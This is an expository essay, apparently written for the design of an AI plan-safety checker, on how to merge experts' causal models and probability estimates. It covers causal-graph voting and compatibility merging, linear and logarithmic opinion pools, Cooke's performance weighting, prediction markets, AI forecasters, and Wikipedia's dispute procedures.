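In *Aggregating Causal Judgments*, Bradley, Dietrich and List (2014) asked whether a group could vote on each arrow in a causal graph. In one of their examples, an aid agency consults three experts on famine. All three agree that rainfall affects crop yields, but they disagree about the other causal links.

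| Expert | Crop yields affect famine | Famine affects political conflict | Political conflict affects crop yields |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes |

No expert's graph has a cycle, but the graph produced by majority vote has one, from crop yields to famine to conflict and back to crop yields. A program can't predict outcomes by working from causes to effects, because the cycle has no starting point. The equations might have several solutions or none. If they had none, the checker would approve every plan, as it does with contradictory claims.

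Bradley and colleagues prove that with three or more variables, no rule for combining graphs meets all four of these conditions:

- Universal domain. The rule accepts any combination of acyclic graphs.
- Acyclicity. The merged graph never contains a cycle.
- Unbiasedness. Whether the merged graph has an arrow from X to Y depends only on the experts' views about that arrow, and the rule doesn't favour including it or leaving it out.
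- Non-dictatorship. No expert's graph always wins.

Universal domain may be the easiest condition to give up here. If the experts agree on the order of events and agree that causes come before their effects, no voting threshold can produce a cycle. Conflict this year can damage next year's harvest, so the model would need separate variables for each year, and a flood model could have a river level for each hour. Dated variables let a model represent feedback without a cycle.

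A high threshold also prevents cycles. With m variables, requiring more than (m − 1)/m of the votes for each arrow is always enough, for nearly the same reason as in List and Pettit's supermajority rule. The famine example has four variables, so each arrow would need more than 75% of the votes, and three experts would have to be unanimous. Bradley and colleagues point out that strict thresholds can leave a graph with few arrows or none.

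Dropping arrows that lack majority support would be dangerous in a safety model. If the experts leave a claim such as "the gate holds" undecided, a plan that relies on it fails the check. But a missing arrow amounts to a claim that one thing has no direct effect on another. Suppose three experts all think that opening the gate could flood a village, but one thinks the water would arrive through the river, another through the groundwater, and the third through a broken levee. Each arrow has only one supporter, so majority voting removes every path from the gate to the village. The checker could then prove that opening the gate is harmless to the village, which all three experts deny. Bradley and colleagues describe this kind of case in general terms but offer no solution.

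With dated variables, the operators could include every arrow that any expert proposes without risking a cycle. This seems the best voting rule for a safety checker, although it lets one careless contributor add dependencies that block good plans. The rule also doesn't supply any equations. Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the graph before combining the experts' probabilities, and suggest that a group might sometimes let one trusted expert draw the graph and then share the work of estimating the probabilities.

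### Merging only compatible models

Alrajeh and colleagues take a different approach and merge two models only if they are compatible. For each variable C that the models share and at least one of them explains, one model must contain at least as much information about C as the other. If M₁ contains at least as much as M₂, they write M₁ ≽_C M₂. This requires three conditions:

| Condition | In symbols | Meaning |
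| --- | --- | --- |
| MI1 | Par_M₂(C) = the immediate M₂-ancestors of C in M₁ | M₁ may add steps between a cause and its effect, but must agree on which shared variables come directly before C |
| MI2 | Every path in M₁ from an exogenous variable to C passes through Par_M₂(C) | M₁ has no outside influence on C that bypasses the parents in M₂ |
| MI3 | (M₁, u₁) ⊨ [X ← x](C = c) if and only if (M₂, u₂) ⊨ [X ← x](C = c) | If we fix all the other shared variables, both models give C the same value in every context |

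Par_M₂(C) means the parents of C in M₂. An immediate M₂-ancestor of C is a variable of M₂ that has a path to C in M₁ passing through no other variable of M₂. In MI3, X is the set of all shared variables except C.

For example, the dam operator's model may have the gate's opening directly determine the river level in town. A hydrologist's model has the opening determine the flow in the channel, which determines the level. The hydrologist's model adds a step, but the two models agree on how the level depends on the opening. MI1 to MI3 all hold, so the merged model uses the hydrologist's equation for the river level.

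If a variable appears in only one model, the merged model takes its equation from that model. If it appears in both, the merged model takes the equation from the model that is more informative about the variable. Alrajeh and colleagues prove that if the models are equally informative about it, their equations for it are the same, so the merged model can use either.

MI2 is often too strict. If the hydrologist also includes rain that falls below the dam, the river can rise without the gate opening, which violates MI2. Alrajeh and colleagues therefore allow models to agree relative to a default setting. If the operator's experience comes entirely from dry weather, the models can still merge, with "no rain" as the default.

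#### What the merge guarantees

For compatible models, Alrajeh and colleagues prove that:

- the merged graph is acyclic
- one variable affects another in the merged model, directly or indirectly, exactly when it does so in any expert's model that contains both
- every conclusion about an expert's own variables remains the same, provided that exogenous variables the models don't share have their default values
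- the order of merging doesn't matter, as long as each merge is possible

The merged model therefore passes the conservativity test for every contributor. Overseers can also use it to answer questions that no expert could answer alone, such as what would happen if the AI opened the gate while a crew blocked the channel.

The default setting matters a great deal because the merged model agrees with the operator in dry weather but follows the hydrologist's equation in a storm, when it isn't guaranteed to preserve the operator's predictions. That is probably the right result, but the store should record the default so that nobody cites the operator's experience to support a release during heavy rain.

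Alrajeh and colleagues' rule rejects incompatible models, so it does not meet Bradley and colleagues' universal domain condition, which requires a rule to accept any set of acyclic graphs. Alrajeh and colleagues consider that it gives up only a different requirement, the one against favouring a link's presence or absence. In practice, the rule seems to avoid the impossibility result mostly by giving no answer when models are incompatible, which is better for a safety checker than giving an answer with no basis in the models.

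The method also assumes that a shared name means the same thing in both models, so experts need to align their vocabularies first. Checking compatibility can be slow. If each model lists the value of every variable in every possible situation, checking takes time polynomial in the size of those lists, but the lists grow exponentially with the number of variables. If the models use compact equations instead, the problem is co-NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

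### Two models of famine

In a version of the famine example that Alrajeh and colleagues consider, two experts agree that rainfall affects crop yields and that crop yields affect famine. They disagree about political conflict:

- The first thinks conflict causes famine only by reducing crop yields.
- The second thinks conflict causes famine directly and has no effect on crop yields.

Neither model contains at least as much information about famine as the other. Conflict is a parent of famine in the second expert's model, but in the first expert's model every path from conflict to famine passes through crop yields. The second model also contains crop yields, so MI1 fails. It also fails when the two models are swapped, and the experts disagree similarly about crop yields.

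MI3 turns this into the practical question of whether more conflict leads to more famine when crop yields stay the same. The second expert says yes, at least for some level of crop yields, and the first says no. The aid agency could look for regions with similar harvests but different levels of conflict. The question is more useful than a message that two graphs differ, because it identifies the evidence that would settle the dispute.

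Voting can give an answer where this method gives none. In Bradley and colleagues' original version, a third expert thinks that conflict both disrupts food distribution and reduces crop yields. A majority then supports every arrow in the third expert's graph, which has no cycle. The result is plausible and keeps both paths that an aid agency might worry about, but the vote doesn't show how strong either effect is.

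### Isolating a disagreement

Two large models will often disagree somewhere, but rejecting both because of one variable would be wasteful. Alrajeh and colleagues offer two ways to keep the rest of the models.

The first is partial compatibility, which lets each model include causes of a shared variable that the other omits. Their example uses two models of radicalisation in prisons, which they built from a published study of Pennsylvania and Texas. Both include order in the prison as a cause. In the Pennsylvania model, the causes of disorder are corrupt staff, lax management and prisoners' freedom to roam. In the Texas model, they are rapid growth in inmate numbers, the use of inmates to keep order, and deprivation. These could all be real causes, but neither model predicts what happens when causes from both lists change together.

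The merged model therefore leaves the equation for order partly undefined. It gives a definite answer only if every way of completing the equation would give the same one. A checker should treat any other result as a failure to prove safety. Suppose one engineer has studied how water pressure strains the gate, and another has studied how frost does. Their merged model might leave the combined effect of high water and frost undefined, so the checker couldn't use it to show that a release is safe on a freezing night when the water is high.

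The second way is decomposition, which cuts each model into smaller ones:

1. Divide the endogenous variables into blocks, ordered so that no variable in a later block affects one in an earlier block.
2. Give each block the equations for its own variables.
3. Treat any variable from another block that appears in those equations as an outside input.
4. Compare the matching blocks from different experts, and merge those that are compatible.

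In the prison example, the blocks about the boundary between prisoners and radical communities are fully compatible, but the blocks about order aren't. Alrajeh and colleagues conclude that changing the rules on street clothing or on visits by religious leaders could alter that boundary in both models.

Decomposition also suits the way experts divide their work. Alrajeh and colleagues discuss the inquiry into the death of a child known as Baby P, where experts on social services, the police, the courts and the medical system each covered one part of the case. Social services needed two blocks because a family visit could lead to a court hearing, and the hearing could lead social services to place the child on a protection register. A dam's control room would also need two blocks, since it both affects the river and responds to it.

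These blocks can be reused. The inquiry into the earlier death of Victoria Climbié involved several of the same institutions, so parts of one model could be used in the other. Similarly, a well-tested model of a type of gate could be used in the models of many dams.

How much decomposition helps depends on which part of the model the experts disagree about. If two experts dispute how frost affects the gate, the checker can still evaluate a plan that only changes the town's pump schedule. But it can't approve a fast release, because the disputed block is on the causal path from the release to the harm.

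The real cases show that people have the kind of models the method needs, but they are weak evidence that the method works. In one case, Sampson and colleagues had already combined two models of domestic violence in the same way, without a formal theory. Their work gave no equations, so Alrajeh and colleagues had to assume that the compatibility conditions held. Alrajeh and colleagues also reconstructed the prison models from written descriptions, and they did not measure whether a merged model led to better decisions in any of the cases.

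### Experts who studied different things

An expert may leave out an arrow because they tested for an effect and found none, or because they never considered the possibility. Alrajeh and colleagues' method treats both as disagreement. *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2018) distinguishes the two cases by adding a focus set G(C) to each model, which lists the variables the expert considered as possible causes of C.

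In this method, M₁ "can explain" M₂ with respect to C if:

- both models allow the same values for C
- G₂(C) ⊆ G₁(C), so the first expert considered everything the second did
- whenever we fix the variables in G₂(C), any value of C that M₂ predicts is also possible in M₁, in some context

The merged model then uses M₁'s equation for C. Friedenberg and Halpern give the example of two scientists studying a chemical reaction. One knows that the reaction needs at least 9 units of the two ingredients combined when it is freezing, 5 when cool and 4 when hot. The other never considered whether temperature affects the reaction and assumes it always needs 5, but has found that freezing adds 2 units to the supply of one ingredient. The merged model uses the first scientist's equation for the reaction and the second's for the supply.

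The merged model can contradict an expert's own prediction. If both supplies start at 3 units in freezing weather, the second scientist expects 3 + 5 = 8 units and a reaction. The merged model also gives 8 units but requires 9 for a reaction, so it predicts none. Alrajeh and colleagues' merge would have either kept each expert's predictions or left the models uncombined. Friedenberg and Halpern instead assume that the second scientist's observations came from cool conditions.

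The famine dispute could disappear in the same way. Suppose the first expert never considered a direct effect of conflict on famine, and the second never considered the effect of conflict on crop yields. If the equations fit, the merged model includes both effects and has the same graph as Bradley and colleagues' third expert. If each expert looked for the effect missing from their model and found none, the models remain incompatible. A store for world models should therefore record what each expert considered, for much the same reason it should record confirmations.

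The method can combine two acyclic models into a cyclic one, for instance if one expert has A affecting B and C affecting D, while the other has B affecting C and D affecting A. A quick test is to draw the arrows from both models in one graph. If that graph has no cycle, neither does the merged model.

Explanations that work for each variable separately can also fail when combined. Suppose one engineer says that an alarm sounds exactly when two sensors disagree, and another says that both sensors always show the true river level. In the merged model the alarm could never sound, even if both engineers have heard it. Friedenberg and Halpern refuse to merge models in such cases and recommend more experiments.

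A hidden variable can explain almost anything if its value can change each time. Friedenberg and Halpern therefore count how many different contexts an explanation needs. In one of their examples, a single context explains all the results, while in another the hidden variable needs about 30 different values, each exactly right for its result. They suggest limiting this number. A limit would also make manipulation harder. Without one, the company that sells the dam's electricity could claim to have considered every possible cause of gate failure, and then attribute each worrying test result to a different hidden condition. The store would need evidence for both the company's equation and its list of the causes considered.

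When two models are still incompatible after these steps, both papers suggest keeping them and giving each a probability that reflects how much the decision-maker trusts its author.

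## Pooling probabilities and weighting experts

The discursive dilemma no longer arises once experts give probabilities instead of yes-or-no verdicts. An opinion pool is a formula that combines several experts' probabilities into one. Suppose A, B and C are each certain of their own version of the dam, and the pool gives each version probability 1/3. The gate then holds with probability 2/3, the spillway is clear with probability 2/3, and a fast release is safe with probability 1/3. These numbers are consistent with the constraint because every version in the average satisfies it. According to *Probabilistic opinion pooling generalized. Part one*, the same kinds of conditions that lead to dictatorship for yes-or-no judgments lead only to averaging for probabilities.

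But there is more than one way to average.

### Two averages, two verdicts

Suppose three experts put the chance that the dam fails during a fast release at 0.1%, 1% and 20%, and the specification allows a risk of at most 5%. Each expert i has a weight wᵢ, and the weights add up to 1. The variable x is a possible state of the dam.

- The linear pool is a weighted arithmetic mean: P(x) = w₁P₁(x) + … + wₙPₙ(x).
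- The logarithmic pool is a weighted geometric mean: P(x) = c × P₁(x)^w₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^wₙ, where c rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

With equal weights, the linear pool gives 21.1% ÷ 3, or about 7.0%. The logarithmic pool is easiest to calculate with odds, p/(1 − p). The experts' odds of failure are about 0.001, 0.0101 and 0.25. The pooled odds are the cube root of their product, about 0.0136, which is a probability of about 1.3%. So the release is forbidden under the linear pool and allowed under the logarithmic pool, although the experts and their weights are the same.

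The linear pool depends mostly on the largest number. The third expert's 20% alone keeps the result at 6.7% or more, whatever the other two experts report. The logarithmic pool responds to ratios, which gives more power to anyone who reports a tiny risk. If the first expert says one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the linear pool barely changes, but the logarithmic pool falls from 1.3% to 0.14%. The company that sells the dam's electricity would therefore prefer the logarithmic pool. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that pools of this form are open to manipulation in general.

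In a logarithmic pool, one expert can rule out a state by giving it a probability of exactly zero. If A, B and C are each certain of a different state, every state gets a zero from at least one of them, and the pooled distribution is undefined.

### What each pool preserves

Suppose two experts both put the chance of failure at 20%, but disagree about the cause. One gives a 19% chance that the gate fails first and a 1% chance that the spillway does, and the other gives the reverse. The linear pool gives 20% for failure whether it combines the totals or the separate causes, a property called marginalisation. The logarithmic pool lacks this property. It gives 20% if the experts report only the total, but 9.8% if they report the causes separately. Under a 10% limit, the plan would be permitted if the experts reported the causes separately, even though both think it is twice as risky as the limit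 allows.

With the linear pool, the result depends on whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. For example, the experts at 0.1%, 1% and 20% might receive a sensor reading that is ten times more likely if the dam is about to fail than if it is not. If each expert updates first and the system then averages, the result is 27%. If the system averages first and then updates, the result is 43%. The logarithmic pool gives 12% in either order, a property called external Bayesianity. Dietrich and List (2014) point out in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* that without this property, someone can influence the result by choosing when to disclose information.

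The 43% makes sense, though, if one of the experts is right and the operators don't know which. The third expert gave the alarming reading the highest chance of occurring, so updating the average also raises that expert's share of it, from 33% to 57%. The 27% result leaves out this evidence about which expert is right.

Genest proved in 1984 that no pooling formula can keep both properties. In the version given by Pennock and Wellman (2013), in *Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief*, a pool that satisfies both marginalisation and external Bayesianity must either fail to preserve unanimous opinions or copy a single expert. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports Lindley's objection that a pool isn't a person, so it needn't behave like one person's beliefs. That is a fair defence of a pool as a summary for readers, but a weaker one for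 a safety checker, which would treat the pooled model as one person's beliefs and update it with each sensor reading.

#### Weights that depend on the question

Dietrich and List explain that an expert's weight in a linear pool has to be the same for every event, so the pool can't give a gate engineer more weight on the gate and a hydrologist more weight on the spillway. Suppose the model has three exclusive outcomes: the gate fails first, the spillway fails first, or nothing fails. The engineer gives them 70%, 10% and 20%, and the hydrologist gives them 10%, 70% and 20%. If the merge takes the first probability from the engineer and the second from the hydrologist, those two add up to 140%. In later work, Dietrich and List study premise-based pooling, which combines the probabilities for the basic claims first and then uses them to constrain the rest.

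Pooling each question separately can also discard evidence about who is reliable. In an example from *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), Mr. X asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes the extraterrestrial theory seriously, X should ignore that professor's opinion about the address too. A store that keeps each expert's whole model allows this kind of check.

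### Averaging destroys independence

Suppose two engineers agree that a fault in the gate and a fault in the spillway are independent. One puts the chance of each fault at 10%, and the other at 90%, so their average for each fault is 50%. Their probabilities for both faults occurring together are 1% and 81%, which average to 41%. The faults are therefore no longer independent under the averaged probabilities, because independence would require a joint probability of 50% × 50% = 25%.

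The extra correlation comes from not knowing which engineer to believe. A fault in the gate would be evidence for the pessimist, and so would make a fault in the spillway more likely. If one of the two engineers is right, 41% is a reasonable probability that both parts fail. A slow release needs only one working outlet, so a merged model that stored the two average probabilities and the independence both engineers agreed on would put its risk of failure at 25%, which is too low. A fast release needs both parts, and the same model would overstate its risk by putting the chance that both work at 25% instead of 41%.

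The logarithmic pool gives 25% here, and it always preserves independence when the model contains only two events. But if all the experts agree that the two faults are independent causes of a flood, the logarithmic pool generally makes the faults dependent once the model includes the flood. Pennock and Wellman consider pools in which the relative probability of two states depends only on what the experts said about those states. They prove that such a pool must copy one expert if it preserves both unanimous opinions and every agreed independence between pairs of events.

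This matters for a Bayesian network, which is a graph of variables with a table of conditional probabilities for each one. The obvious way to merge two networks with the same graph is to average their tables one by one. In Pennock and Wellman's example, this gives an event a probability of 52.5% if the arrow points towards it and 63% if the arrow points away, although the experts' beliefs are the same in both cases. The objection is less serious for a causal model, where the direction of an arrow isn't a matter of convention. Dietrich and List think that only independence that reflects causal structure is worth preserving, which is another reason to settle the causal graph first.

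A program can also avoid merging the networks by querying each expert's network separately and taking the linear average of the answers. Pennock and Wellman recommend something similar for computing linear pools, because a single network representing the average would generally need a link between every pair of variables.

### Why shared evidence matters

Suppose a fast release normally has a 1% chance of causing a failure. Three engineers each find a different warning sign (a crack, a leak and some corrosion), and each sign alone raises the chance to 10%. Both pools give 10%, because all three engineers give 10%.

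An estimate of 10% is far too low if the engineers' evidence is independent. Raising the probability from 1% to 10% multiplies the odds by 11, so all three findings multiply them by 11³ = 1,331, which gives a probability of 93%. If the engineers had all read the same report about the crack, 10% would be right. Dietrich and List recommend a multiplicative pool for private evidence. When the experts share a prior, this pool multiplies the prior odds by the factor from each expert's evidence.

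The same choice affects A, B and C. Suppose each is 90% sure of each of their own verdicts, on the gate and on the spillway, and treats the two as independent, with a prior of 50% for each part.

| Pool | Gate holds | Spillway clear | Fast release safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 63% | 63% | 33% |
| Logarithmic | 68% | 68% | 46% |
| Multiplicative | 90% | 90% | 81% |

All three pools give a risk well above 5%, so any of them would block the release. The multiplicative pool gives the lowest risk because it treats A and B as two separate pieces of evidence that the gate holds. If B only assumed this from the survey that A used, the pool has counted that survey twice. The double counting can be detected only by checking where A and B got their claims.

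Extremising is a simpler adjustment that forecasters use when they don't know how much of the evidence overlaps. They average the forecasts and push the result towards 0% or 100%, often by raising the odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 2, an average of 90% becomes about 99%, and 10% becomes about 1%.

Extremising can go badly wrong for rare disasters. The three engineers' 10% is below 50%, so extremising lowers it to 1%, as if nobody had found anything. But their evidence all points towards failure, so the forecast should rise. The formula should push the forecast away from the usual rate of failure, not away from 50%, and the size of the push should depend on how much of the evidence is separate.

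### Discussion before pooling

Another solution is to let the experts share their evidence before pooling their estimates. In the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, a facilitator collects anonymous estimates and reasons, circulates a summary, and asks everyone to estimate again, usually for several rounds. Anonymity makes it harder for a senior engineer to dominate and easier for others to change their minds.

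If the three engineers share their findings, each should raise their estimate to about 93%, and an ordinary average gives the right answer. If they share only their numbers, each sees that the others also said 10% and has no reason to change. So a system for world models should circulate the evidence behind each estimate. It should also avoid multiplying the experts' factors after a discussion, because each estimate already includes everyone's evidence.

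Discussion can also make people copy one another. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, reports that deliberation made groups of different AI models more accurate but didn't help groups of identical ones. Giving agents different evidence also led to more substantial revisions than giving them all the same evidence. These results are a reason to collect independent estimates first, as Delphi does, and to choose a panel whose members don't all rely on the same sources.

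### Earning weights on test questions

Equal weights treat a careful expert and a careless one alike. The most developed alternative is Roger Cooke's classical model, which analysts have used for volcanic eruptions, ice sheets, nuclear safety and the earthquake resistance of utilities. It works like this:

1. Analysts write perhaps ten calibration questions from the experts' field. The experts don't know the answers, but the analysts do or soon will.
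2. For each quantity, every expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile. The range between the outer two should contain the true value 90% of the time.
3. The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match the stated percentiles at least as badly as this one did.
4. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges.
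5. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and experts below a cutoff for calibration get no weight.
6. The merged forecast is a linear pool with these weights.

Suppose seven of ten true values fall outside an expert's 90% ranges. If each value really had a 90% chance of falling inside, seven or more would fall outside in only about one in 110,000 sets of ten. The expert would get practically no weight, even if the ranges were very narrow.

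The method combines the experts' whole distributions instead of averaging their upper and lower limits. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging the limits a severe mistake. If one engineer puts the gate's capacity between 400 and 420 cubic metres a second, and another between 550 and 570, averaging the limits gives 475 to 495, a range that both consider very unlikely. In a study of food-borne illness, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their middle estimates was 533, but the middle of their combined distribution was close to the true number, 200.

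#### Results and critics

Cooke and colleagues analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the usual 5% level. The researchers set performance weights using 80% of each study's calibration questions and tested them on the rest. These weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies, measured by the product of the two scores.

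Performance weighting had the advantage because it gave narrower, much more informative ranges. On the new questions, its average calibration score was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weighting. Both are good results, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. But for a checker used to guard against underestimated risks, narrower ranges are useful only if the calibration holds.

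Critics have questioned the evidence for performance weights. In the first such test, Clemen left out one question at a time and found that performance weights beat equal weights in only 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none when they extended the analysis to 40. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the coin lands on each side equally often. The experts deserve equal weight. But removing one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head likewise gives the missing head only a 32% chance.

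The reply is convincing about that test, but the weights can still be unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues tried all 560 ways of setting aside three questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them that weight ranged from 0 to 1. Colson and Cooke also describe a study in San Diego where equal weights did better however they divided the questions. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both evaluations, but the data are public.

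Cooke and colleagues tested whether some experts are persistently better or just luckier by shuffling answers among the members of each panel a thousand times. If the differences were only luck, the real panel's average calibration score should have exceeded that of 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. This is strong evidence that experts differ in skill, but only for questions like the ones they answered.

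A panel of dam engineers could take such a test, although Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call the method fairly demanding to carry out. For contributors who make many forecasts, a program could update the weights as results arrive. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) shows how to learn these weights. It also matches each pooling method to a proper scoring rule, which rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

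### Edits as bets

In a prediction market, forecasters earn influence by risking money or points. A combinatorial prediction market lets them bet on many connected questions. It stores a shared Bayesian network, and anyone can edit a probability in the network by making a bet.

Many of these markets use Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule. A trader who moves the probability of an event from p to q receives b × ln(q/p) points if the event happens and b × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, where b sets the size of the stakes. Suppose the network gives the gate a 10% chance of failing, and C raises it to 40%. With b = 100, C gains 139 points if the gate fails and loses 41 if it holds. C can also edit a conditional probability, such as the chance of a flood if the gate fails, and the market cancels that bet if the gate holds.

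Every edit changes the same joint probability distribution, so the merged model is always consistent and the probabilities for related questions change too. For example, if C raises the chance of gate failure, the chance that a fast release is safe falls without a separate edit.

DAGGRE and its successor SciCast, two research markets funded by the American intelligence research agency IARPA, put this design into practice. DAGGRE's questions were mainly about world events, and SciCast's about science and technology. Their software had to update every trader's possible gains and losses along with the probabilities, so that traders couldn't bet points they didn't have. *Probability and Asset Updating using Bayesian Networks for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2012) and *Trade-based Asset Model using Dynamic Junction Tree for Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (2014) address this problem.

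Updating the prices is computationally hard in general, but a Bayesian network makes it manageable as long as bets don't force the program to add new links between variables. *Price Updating in Combinatorial Prediction Markets with Bayesian Networks* (Pennock, 2012) identifies exactly which bets preserve the structure of a suitable network, and shows that even a very basic set of bets requires a network of this kind. Traders therefore can't freely connect any two questions, although a surprising connection may be an expert's most valuable contribution.

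The current probability is also the latest trader's, as with a last-writer-wins register, except that a trader who overwrites someone else's number loses points if the new one is worse. This works when traders have enough points to correct each other and the questions are settled soon. It has two serious problems for a dam.

- Bets on rare events pay very little. If the market puts the risk at 1% and an expert correctly lowers it to 0.1%, the expert gains 0.9 points when nothing happens and loses 230 if the dam fails.
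- Some bets never pay out. If the checker blocks the fast release, nobody learns whether it would have damaged the gate, and the market cancels every bet on that question. A contributor could exaggerate the danger at no cost by making sure that the release never happens.

The electricity company has different incentives, and might accept a large loss in the market if a lower risk estimate let it sell more power.

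### Adding AI forecasters to the pool

AI systems now forecast about as well as professionals. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by an average of 0.26 points a question in the summer 2026 tournament run by Metaculus, a forecasting platform. That difference could easily be chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

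The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reached a similar conclusion in July 2026. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the institute compared new AI systems with human forecasts from 2024. The objection is reasonable, although Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions. But the Metaculus professionals competed in 2026, and their result was just as close.

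Adding more AI forecasters doesn't always help. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 AI forecasters scored 12 points per question below the professionals. Metaculus had already found in the spring that pools of up to about ten of the best systems did well and larger ones did worse. According to *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), frontier models' forecasts can also be highly correlated, so a hundred of them may provide little more evidence than one.

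A weaker forecaster can still improve a strong pool. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) added four fairly weak language models to existing forecasts, mostly from prediction markets and human crowds, on 4,974 questions. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The best model's score was 25% worse than the existing forecasts' score, but combining the two improved on the existing forecasts by 3.35%.

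The reason is that the model's disagreements with the existing forecast carried information. Let d be the model's forecast minus the existing one, e the existing forecast minus the outcome, and E the average. Moving the existing forecast by λd improves its expected score by up to E[de]²/E[d²], which is reached when λ = −E[de]/E[d²]. The improvement is zero if the model's disagreements are unrelated to the existing forecast's errors and large if they usually point in the right direction, so the model's own accuracy isn't enough to determine it.

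The benefit fell by about half when the models were shown the existing forecast first, so they should forecast before seeing other people's numbers. The benefit was also small in busy markets, where the market forecast probably already reflected most of the models' information. A later test on 1,173 new questions found a similar gain, but the estimate was too uncertain to confirm the result.

Other studies differ on how much a mixture helps. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) found that on actively traded markets, a mixture with about a third of the weight on its AI system and the rest on the market price beat either alone. On an easier set of questions, where the AI beat the market, adding the market price didn't help. In a tournament on new ventures, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) found no gain from combining the best human's predictions with the best model's. These results are compatible,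 since a mixture helps only if each source has information the other lacks.

In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026), people who used AI only to check a guess they had already made did much worse than people working alone, though that group had just nine people. An overseer who signs off on an AI's estimate may therefore add less than one who submits a separate forecast.

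Pooling can also count the same evidence twice. ForecastBench gives AI systems the market price with some questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that none of the forecasters with enough settled questions clearly beat the price they were given. Pooling such a forecast with the market would mostly count the price twice. An AI system that helps write the world model could cause the same problem if its estimates came from reading the other experts' contributions.

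### Do track records carry over to rare disasters?

The risks that matter most for oversight have much lower probabilities than the events in forecasting tournaments, and ordinary scores barely reflect errors in such low probabilities. Suppose the true chance of a disaster is 0.1%. A forecaster who always says 1%, ten times too high, has an average Brier score only 0.00008 worse than one who says 0.1%. The improvement that Tiwari and colleagues measured was about 30 times that difference. So a forecaster could be near the top of a leaderboard and still be wrong about rare disasters by a factor of ten.

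Cooke's method has a similar limit. If a well-calibrated expert gives 90% ranges for ten calibration questions, about one true value should fall outside them. Ten questions can expose severe overconfidence, but they can't show whether events the expert calls one-in-a-million happen that often. Colson and Cooke note that researchers rarely get to observe the quantities the experts were hired to estimate, and Cooke and colleagues accept that success on calibration questions might not extend to those quantities.

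Sometimes forecasters' track records are too similar to guide weighting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics did equally well on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025. Their short-term accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer either group's estimates of long-term catastrophes.

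Track records are more useful for the parts of a rare disaster that engineers can test, such as how often sensors fail or how quickly the river rises after rain. Experts who do well on those parts deserve more weight there. The calculation that combines the parts must also account for causes that disable several safeguards at once, and an expert's good record on each safeguard separately is no evidence about those. If two safeguards each fail one time in a thousand and are independent, both fail one time in a million. If there is also a one-in-ten-thousand chance that a single cause, such as ice, disables both, the risk is about a hundred times higher.

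When the risk limit is as low as one in a million, it is probably safer to use test results to exclude badly calibrated experts than to give the best performer all the weight. The remaining experts could then go into a linear pool. With a hundred experts weighted equally, any one of them could block the plan by putting the risk above one in ten thousand. That gives one person a lot of power, but a logarithmic pool would let a few very confident optimists outweigh a warning that can't be tested against any track record.

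## Wikipedia: settling disputes by procedure

Wikipedia's volunteers combine edits from millions of strangers without giving anyone's opinion a numerical weight. They usually can't tell whether another editor is an engineer, so they judge a claim by its sources rather than by who added it.

### What happens to a disputed edit

Suppose Wikipedia had an article on the dam that described the gate as sound, and C changed "sound" to "cracked". If A objected, the dispute could go through these steps:

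1. Reversion. A restores the old text. If either of them reverts the page more than three times in a day, an administrator will usually block that editor for a while.
2. Discussion. A and C argue on the article's talk page.
3. Outside opinions. According to Wikipedia's *Dispute resolution requests/Guide*, two editors with a simple disagreement can ask a third for an informal view, and editors with a complex one can go to the dispute resolution noticeboard. Neither gives a binding answer.
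4. Request for comment. An editor posts a short, neutral question and invites the whole community to discuss it, usually for 30 days.
5. Closure. Someone who took no part reads the discussion and writes down what it decided. Any uninvolved editor can close most discussions but must be ready to justify the result, according to Wikipedia's closure requests page.
6. Sanctions. Administrators can lock the page or block editors who keep fighting, and they have extra powers in topics with a long history of trouble.
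7. Arbitration. An elected committee hears serious disputes about conduct that the community has failed to resolve, and its rulings are binding.

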